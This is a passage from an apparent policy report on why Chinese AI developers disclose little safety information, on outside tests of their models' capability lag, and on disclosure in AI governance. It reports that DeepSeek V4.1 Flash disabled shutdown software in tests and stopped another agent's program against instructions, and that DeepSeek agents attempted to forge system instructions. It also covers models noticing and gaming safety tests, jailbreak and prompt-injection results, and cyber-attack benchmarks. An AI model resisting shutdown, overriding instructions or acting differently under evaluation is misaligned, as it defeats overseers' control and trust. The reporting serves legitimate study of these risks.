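Compliance has been poor on both sides. Z.ai and Mistral signed in Seoul but still haven't published a framework, and DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledges but didn't say clearly whether it had tested its V3.2 model for safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that even companies with detailed frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a dangerous limit.

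### Rivalry with the United States

Chinese developers also have to consider how American officials might use what they publish. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training on American models' outputs without permission (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation "groundless". According to the Future of Life Institute, the United States also alleges that leading Chinese companies have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

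Trade restrictions accompany the accusations. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the United States has limited sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues heard more complaints about export controls and blacklists than about tariffs, and the most common request was for Washington to remove companies from its blacklists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against listings they consider unjustified. Chinese officials also treat the restrictions themselves as a safety problem. TC260 lists export controls among the risks to AI supply chains, and Chen included blacklists and technology controls among six dangers from AI.

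None of the accused companies seems to have said that it withheld a result for this reason, but disclosure could plausibly hurt them. A full account of a model's training data might help American investigators show that the data included outputs from Claude or ChatGPT. Details of the hardware might reveal the use of restricted chips. According to Graylin and colleagues, training for the best Chinese models still relies largely on advanced Nvidia chips that developers reach through partners abroad. A high score on a hacking test could be used to argue for tighter controls.

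The first two worries concern how a developer built its model, which is what Chinese companies disclose most freely. DeepSeek, for example, has published details of its hardware. Chinese developers rarely publish refusal rates, even though an American official could learn nothing about chips or distillation from them. The worry about hacking scores is more consistent with what developers withhold, but Moonshot published such a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro later in the same autumn that the agencies accused it.

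U.S. officials have also blocked a model they considered dangerous. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system identified thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. In June, the company released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive, according to the Future of Life Institute. Officials later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol model. A developer could conclude that convincingly documenting a model's dangers makes a ban more likely. However, there is no evidence that Anthropic's publications caused the suspension, and the company published an embarrassing account of its own incidents the following month.

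The suspension also gave foreign companies a reason to distrust any safety body under American control. A month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test every advanced model, whatever its country of origin. Critics replied that this might still leave Washington in control, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Hassabis did not explain how the body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

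Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access rather than from technological barriers. His company had benefited from that approach in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 was winning praise in Silicon Valley while the Trump administration still debated how to release Anthropic's models. Z.ai would have had little commercial reason to disrupt that praise by reporting how GLM-5.2 could be misused.

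Governments can discourage sharing too. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report that The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed in October. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. The laboratory leaders Graylin and colleagues met said they had felt no pressure to close their weights. But if the limits are under serious discussion, a Chinese developer that published alarming results might strengthen the case for them.

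### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Companies often keep information from competitors to protect their technology. OpenAI, for example, has said that a non-disclosure agreement covers what outside testers learn before a release. But this motive does not explain well why developers of open-weight models withhold safety information. Luong (2026) points out in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights. Developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. When a company has already given competitors the whole model, withholding how often it refuses to help with a crime does little to protect the company's technology.

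A developer that withholds safety information may be protecting its sales. Chinese users pay little for text models, so foreign customers account for a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue, according to Graylin and colleagues. A bank choosing between two models might reject the one with published weaknesses, even if the other model's developer has published no safety information. These customers could also push developers to disclose more if enough of them refused to buy models without test results.

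Some safety information has commercial value. A test loses its usefulness if developers can train on the questions, so Moonshot has a legitimate reason to keep its hacking benchmark private. That reason could justify withholding the questions, but not the score.

Lawsuits are a greater worry in the United States. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Google face wrongful-death claims alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died by suicide. If either company had published a test that showed this behaviour, lawyers could cite it as proof that the company knew of the danger. But concealing a known danger could look worse in court, so the threat of a lawsuit can also be a reason to disclose. OpenAI publishes far more about safety than most of the developers in the index.

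### Small teams and missing tests

Sometimes a developer may have nothing to publish. In its survey answers, for example, Z.ai described a safety centre of ten or more people but no independent tests for dangerous capabilities. Graylin and colleagues report that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not a research priority. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* includes a similar account from Clement Neo, who co-founded the testing company Neo Research. Neo said Chinese laboratories had focused mainly on capability benchmarks, while companies such as Anthropic had invested heavily in alignment research.

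Several people in Shanghai blamed the American chip controls, saying that developers with too little computing power will cut corners on testing. They want the chips, so they have an interest in saying this. The argument is also much weaker for tests that need little computing power. Alibaba's engineers collected 3,840 answers just to measure Qwen 3's ability on competition mathematics. Testing the same number of harmful requests would probably have taken less computing power, since a refusal is usually shorter than a mathematical argument. Long hacking exercises, and trials in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help, need far more resources, and a shortage of chips or staff could plausibly rule them out.

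xAI shows that a lack of chips isn't the only cause of a weak safety programme. American export controls don't restrict its purchases, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

Chinese developers also appear to do some testing. DeepSeek eventually published its safety report on R1, and the Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba Cloud with a safety strategy that involves both the Qwen team and a separate security team. Chinese developers have probably run more tests for harmful content than they have published. There is much less evidence about their testing for risks from biological weapons and loss of control.

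### Little to gain

A developer that discloses a weakness gives critics something to quote. The China Media Project used DeepSeek's published jailbreak figures in an article about why China trails on "a basic safety issue". The criticism may be deserved, but other companies would notice that DeepSeek had supplied the evidence. Withholding the figures would have protected DeepSeek only partly, because the critics also ran their own tests.

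Developers gain little in the AI Safety Index by sharing safety information. Z.ai answered the survey for the July 2026 edition and scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not respond. Chinese companies most want to be removed from US government blacklists, but the government has not offered this in return for safety results.

Developers also depend on different people. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Graylin and colleagues, so the opinion of a foreign nonprofit may matter very little to it. Z.ai needs investors. CAISI notes that it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and planned a second listing in Shanghai. A company preparing to sell shares might well want a reputation for responsibility, though the listing itself can't explain Z.ai's openness, since the company had already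 answered two surveys by then. However, Alibaba has had shares on foreign exchanges for years and still doesn't answer the surveys.

### Comparing the companies

If one of these reasons explained most of why companies withhold safety information, companies in the same situation should behave alike. The table shows how similar their behavior is. The last two columns give the position in the July 2026 index.

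| Developer | Must follow Chinese registration rules at home | US alleges distillation or Chinese military ties | Releases its main models' weights | Answered the survey | Has a published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No | No | Yes |
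| Meta | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Z.ai and DeepSeek are subject to the same national rules and both face American accusations, but only Z.ai answers questions from a foreign organisation that grades developers. Neither Chinese law nor rivalry is therefore enough to keep a company silent. However, DeepSeek has published more than Z.ai about its agents' misbehaviour during training, including an attempt to forge system instructions. It seems willing to tell other engineers about problems that it won't discuss with the foreign organisation.

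xAI and Mistral stay silent without any of the pressures specific to China. In May 2026, while the survey was open, xAI agreed to let CAISI test its models before release. It was evidently willing to share some safety information with its own government that spring, but not to answer a nonprofit's questions in public. This is the pattern that people often attribute to Chinese law.

Publishing a framework correlates with nationality much more closely than answering the survey does. All five American developers have published one, and none of the other four have. The Future of Life Institute links the latest, fuller versions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Law can't be the only reason, since some American companies published frameworks years before anyone required them, and Mistral had not published one despite the European deadlines. Still, xAI updated its framework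 in the same period that it stopped answering the survey, which suggests that a legal requirement can make a company publish a document even after it has lost interest in volunteering information.

Changes in which companies answered the survey are evidence against explanations based on lasting conditions, such as trade secrets and legal risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer the survey for the July 2025 edition but answered the next one. Meta missed two editions before replying in 2026. Their trade secrets had not become less valuable, and lawsuits against the industry had multiplied. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already finished in the top three without replying, so they didn't need the points. Most likely, somebody in charge changed their mind, perhaps because coming laws would force some disclosure anyway.

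These comparisons best support the explanation that Chinese developers have no legal duty to publish safety results and gain little by doing so. That fits both the small number of published results and the ability of a willing company, such as Z.ai, to answer questions. Rivalry probably makes Chinese developers more careful about training data and about anything they give American officials, but it doesn't explain why they omit ordinary refusal rates. Trade secrecy is a weak explanation for companies that give their models away. The promises developers made in China don't explain the withholding either, because they included a promise of openness.

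It remains a serious possibility that developers haven't run the tests, especially for biological weapons and loss of control. Outsiders can't tell this apart from deliberate withholding, because no results are published in either case. A Chinese rule requiring publication would help distinguish the two. Developers who then released results for existing models within days would probably have had them already, while those who asked for six months would probably still have to run the tests.

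## Outside tests of Chinese models and the size of the performance gap

Outsiders who can test a released model themselves don't have to wait for its developer to publish test results. Government institutes in the United States and Britain, private firms, and a group in Beijing have tested several Chinese models. They measured how readily the models help with dangerous requests and how far the models trail the best American ones. Testers usually express this gap as a capability lag, the time between the leading model reaching a score and another group's best model matching it.

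### Testing without the developer's help

The simplest way to test a Chinese model from outside is to download its weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the American government's testing centre, copied the model from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. Z.ai didn't have to agree to the tests and couldn't see the questions. (CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)

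A tester who sets up a model badly will underrate it. CAISI therefore checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for mathematics problems, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. It switched off American models' outer filters when measuring their abilities, so that a blocked answer would not be mistaken for an inability.

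Testers can also send requests to the developer's own service. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash this way in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, computing power or special access. A developer may run filters on its service that the download lacks, so the two methods can give different results for the same model.

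A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that indecisive leaders at the Commerce Department left the results unpublished for months. During that time, the American government was withholding safety information from R1's users.

### Turning scores into months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates an open-weight model's lag by subtracting the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score from the open-weight model's release date.

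Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, available since 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind.

Dividing the gap in points by the yearly rise in the best score gives an estimate of the lag in years. A 5-point gap is a lag of 4 months if the best score rises by 15 points a year, but 8 months if it rises by only 7.5.

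Converting between points and months works poorly when progress comes in jumps. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that leading open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of 4 months and 8 points. Those figures would imply that the frontier rises 24 points a year. Yet GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are also about 8 points apart, came out more than eight months apart. A jump can explain this mismatch, because a new closed model may be far ahead of an open model in points even though its predecessor was level with that open model a few weeks earlier.

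The estimated lags are also less certain than they look. Epoch gives K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, K2.6 would have been more than eight months behind, since GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. At the top, it would have been ahead of every closed model in Epoch's table at its release. This comparison exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because the other models' scores have similar ranges and probably share some of the same errors.

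CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing, to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit the models' successes and failures. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is ability, δ is difficulty and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task.

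CAISI then converts abilities into a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. In its spring 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found that the model lagged by about 8 months and performed much like GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about 2 months old.

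The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. DeepSeek chose which results to report, which could have made its model look stronger even if nobody trained it on the questions.

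In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested only cyber ability. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best models from four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

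AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. This would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost 7 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lagged further behind on this network.

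AISI cautions against using these results to infer a lag in other abilities, such as biology. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Its internal tests in 2025 had shown open models 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks.

Two other evaluations of GLM-5.2 agree fairly well with AISI's. CAISI found its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was 4 months older, and its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was 6 months older. Irregular, a private testing firm, found it roughly similar to both models on cyber tasks but less reliable. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

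### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and a model must turn each flaw into a working attack.

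| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks on which the model gained full control of the target | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench. The testers called their results preliminary and did not say how many months Kimi K3 trails US models. They based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

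Kimi K3 still finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, since The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

As of early December, neither institute seems to have published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the two developers' newer models.

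### How the models handle dangerous requests

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how CAISI asked. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI sent, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated bad intent. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either.

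In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer would therefore count against the model even though it would be of little use to an attacker.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking through instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to generate new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American models. CAISI's results provide information on agent security that Z.ai had not.

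These results are better than those of earlier Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. But because users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, a test of the original model shows only the minimum help that a determined attacker could get.

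Fangcun tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for loss of control. In one test, the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, and it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several respects. Fangcun ran the tests from 4 to 25 October, but the version it names came out on 17 October, so some of the earlier runs may have used a different version.

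### How Chinese developers have replied

DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Fangcun's results. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot don't seem to have replied publicly to the government tests either, so their launch claims are the closest thing to a competing account. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

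Chinese editors did respond to a different American report, in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put Chinese AI 3 to 12 months behind. Their preface to the translation in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) says that the report doesn't represent objective fact and that American hawks use such claims to lobby for suppressing China. The preface disputes the report's motives but offers no other measurement of the gap.

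### Scores since October 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models, publishes the best-known composite score. On 26 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on its index, 3 points behind the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). A month later, K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

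The 3-point and 18-point gaps, measured a month apart, are not comparable because they come from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index. The newer version adds benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse. In June, for instance, yaroslavvb recorded 51 points for GLM-5.2 on version 4.1, more than the newer K3.1 Pro has now. Anthropic also released a stronger model between the two measurements.

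Scores from the same version can be compared fairly. On version 4.1, GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, the same as GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored 60. Calculating K3.1 Pro's lag in the same way would require older American models' scores on the new version.

Bloomberg Intelligence reported a much smaller gap in October. On the public benchmark LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, a difference of about 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. This percentage doesn't measure how many months DeepSeek is behind, which depends on when the best American score was 81. If that was a year ago, for example, DeepSeek is a year behind.

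Epoch AI found a longer lag on cyber tasks. In October, its *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index and matched the level closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier. Tom's Hardware describes this as a gap in "intelligence", but the index measures only cyber ability.

In November, the Israeli firm A Security got the opposite result. It planted vulnerabilities in newly built web applications, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. However, the firm did not test any Anthropic model, and it ran every model inside its own system, which gave the models leads to follow. The test shows that Chinese models are very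 good at finding vulnerabilities, a useful part of hacking, and that a lag measured on one kind of attack may not apply to another.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source (2026) | What it compared | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | Five fields | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight with closed models | General ability | 4 on average |
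| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 with closed models | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with American models | Several fields | About 6 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Some of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. This distinction made little difference in spring 2026, though it will matter more as Alibaba and others keep their best models closed. On Epoch's index, the open Kimi K2.6 was ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus and far ahead of OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, so the best open models and the best Chinese models were the same. The different groupings therefore can't explain why CAISI found a lag twice as long as Epoch's that May.

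Public benchmarks are a likelier cause, because developers can train on the questions or concentrate on the skills that well-known tests measure. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But private tests can overstate the gap. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host makes the model look weaker. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models itself.

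Published estimates of the lag compare only the models each side has chosen to release, because nobody outside the companies can include unreleased ones. An American developer may be using a much better model internally, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a Chinese developer may be doing the same.

Scores also don't reflect the cost of each attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated network in AISI's study cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help if the model fails at random, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

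Chip shortages are just as hard to see in a benchmark. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's supply of advanced chips and memory is still its main constraint. A test of one copy of a model doesn't show how many copies its developer can run, or whether the developer has enough chips to train the next model. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to chips. The article forecasts that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could widen the lag to as much as nine months.

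### What outside tests can and can't replace

Outside testing works well for questions about a released model and poorly for questions about the company that made it.

| Question | Can outsiders answer it by testing? |
|---|---|
| What can the released model do? | Yes |
| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Yes |
| Can attackers get around its safeguards? | Partly, since testers try only some attacks |
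| Did the model cause incidents during training? | No, only the developer has the records |
| How does the developer use its models internally? | No |
| How dangerous is its next model? | No, unless the developer gives access |
| Could a thief steal its unreleased weights? | No, short of an attempted break-in |

A low score on ExploitBench, for example, is no evidence that the developer's sandboxes work. Theft matters even for an open-weight model, because a thief could obtain the weights before release, without safeguards the developer still planned to add.

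Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* describes research from June 2026 in which Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Fangcun says V4.1 Flash also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use could be better or worse than in the tests.

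The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warned in a joint report in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is true of any model, including American ones, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests. Testers could use a developer's records to decide which requests to try.

### Warning time

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time". Defenders can use it to fix weaknesses a closed model can exploit before anyone can download an open-weight model with the same ability.

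In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one would have matched these two between August and November. AISI warned against assuming that this would happen, because its study showed only that open models had caught up with earlier progress. In July, Kimi K3 was well short of the best American models. Since then, no government test seems to have settled whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview.

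Defenders rarely have the whole lag between closed and open models to prepare. In a hypothetical case, a closed model released on 1 January can break into a widely used hospital records system, and an open model can do the same on 1 July. If the closed model's developer reports the danger immediately and the software's maker needs two months to write a fix, hospitals have four months to install it. If the developer waits until 1 April to report it, they have one month. A Western developer that delays reporting can therefore use up much of the warning time that its lead provides.

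Chinese developers can allow a little more time for testing by announcing a model before releasing its weights. Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July.

Testers have to work quickly to use the short period before a developer releases a model's weights. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after anyone could download the model. AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released them. Four days was enough to warn defenders that a stronger open model was coming, but not enough for most organisations to repair their networks.

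## Why unequal disclosure matters for governance

Outside testers can give defenders some warning of what a Chinese model can do. But governments and companies often need information that only the developers have when they decide whether to slow down, what rules to write and how far to trust a rival. People who worry about the disclosure asymmetry make four arguments of uneven strength. They say it undermines promises that depend on what competitors do, makes an AI race more dangerous, leaves regulators unable to compare companies, and lets politicians make claims that nobody can check.

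### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

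The new policy still contains promises about "highly capable" models, but they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Anthropic defines these models as ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

| Anthropic has good evidence that... | Anthropic will... | What it would need to know about Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, as long as its lead lasts | How capable their unreleased models are, and what they plan to train |
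| every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | match or exceed their precautions, delaying if it must | Their test results, safeguards, security and rules for internal use |
| a competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | How the precaution works, how well, and what it costs |

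Without the evidence, Anthropic has no duty to delay, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information. DeepSeek's silence therefore, if anything, removes a reason for Anthropic to wait, rather than obliging it to be more careful.

The promise in the middle row applies only if every relevant competitor can make its case, so a single silent company stops it from applying. That company could be xAI as easily as DeepSeek. Anthropic would also have to rule out OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both closer rivals than any Chinese developer, before it could claim a clear lead. Chinese secrecy will affect these promises mainly if the American developers have already satisfied one another.

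Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and a company that would lose sales by delaying has a motive to find it too weak. Anthropic's July 2026 version still included the appendix with these promises.

### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Willison puts the number of signatures at 1,324, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it. The signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but did not ask for one immediately, as thezvi points out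 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the coordination with China would have four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

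Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Beijing responded mostly to these requests. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, likewise expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in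 second place.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again called for coordination with China alongside chip export controls.

If the two countries agreed to slow AI development, Washington would need to know whether a Chinese laboratory had a large training run under way and how much of its research it had handed over to AI, and Beijing would need to know the same about OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither side could learn this from a system card or a technical report, because these describe finished models. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). There is also no agreed measure of the speed of AI development, and Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

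Evaluators inside the laboratories could find out more, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. But he names METR, an American organisation, as a suitable evaluator. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on METR's assessment of American laboratories, just as American officials would want more than a Chinese institute's assessment of DeepSeek.

The value of shared safety information depends on the kind of contest the two sides are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In a one-off contest of that kind, learning that a rival has slowed down is no reason to slow down too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is instead a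 trust dilemma. Each country would rather cooperate if the other does, because racing risks disaster for both, but would rather race if the other races. Evidence about the rival's behaviour could then decide whether either side slows down.

A model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for both possibilities and for a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The New Indian Express thinks Amodei had that case in mind. According to the newspaper, the laggard in the model stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. That would be a reason to show Beijing detailed evidence of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei wrote one sentence about sharing incident data with China and three paragraphs about chips. However, the model only shows what would follow if incident reports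 changed minds in Beijing, not that they would.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

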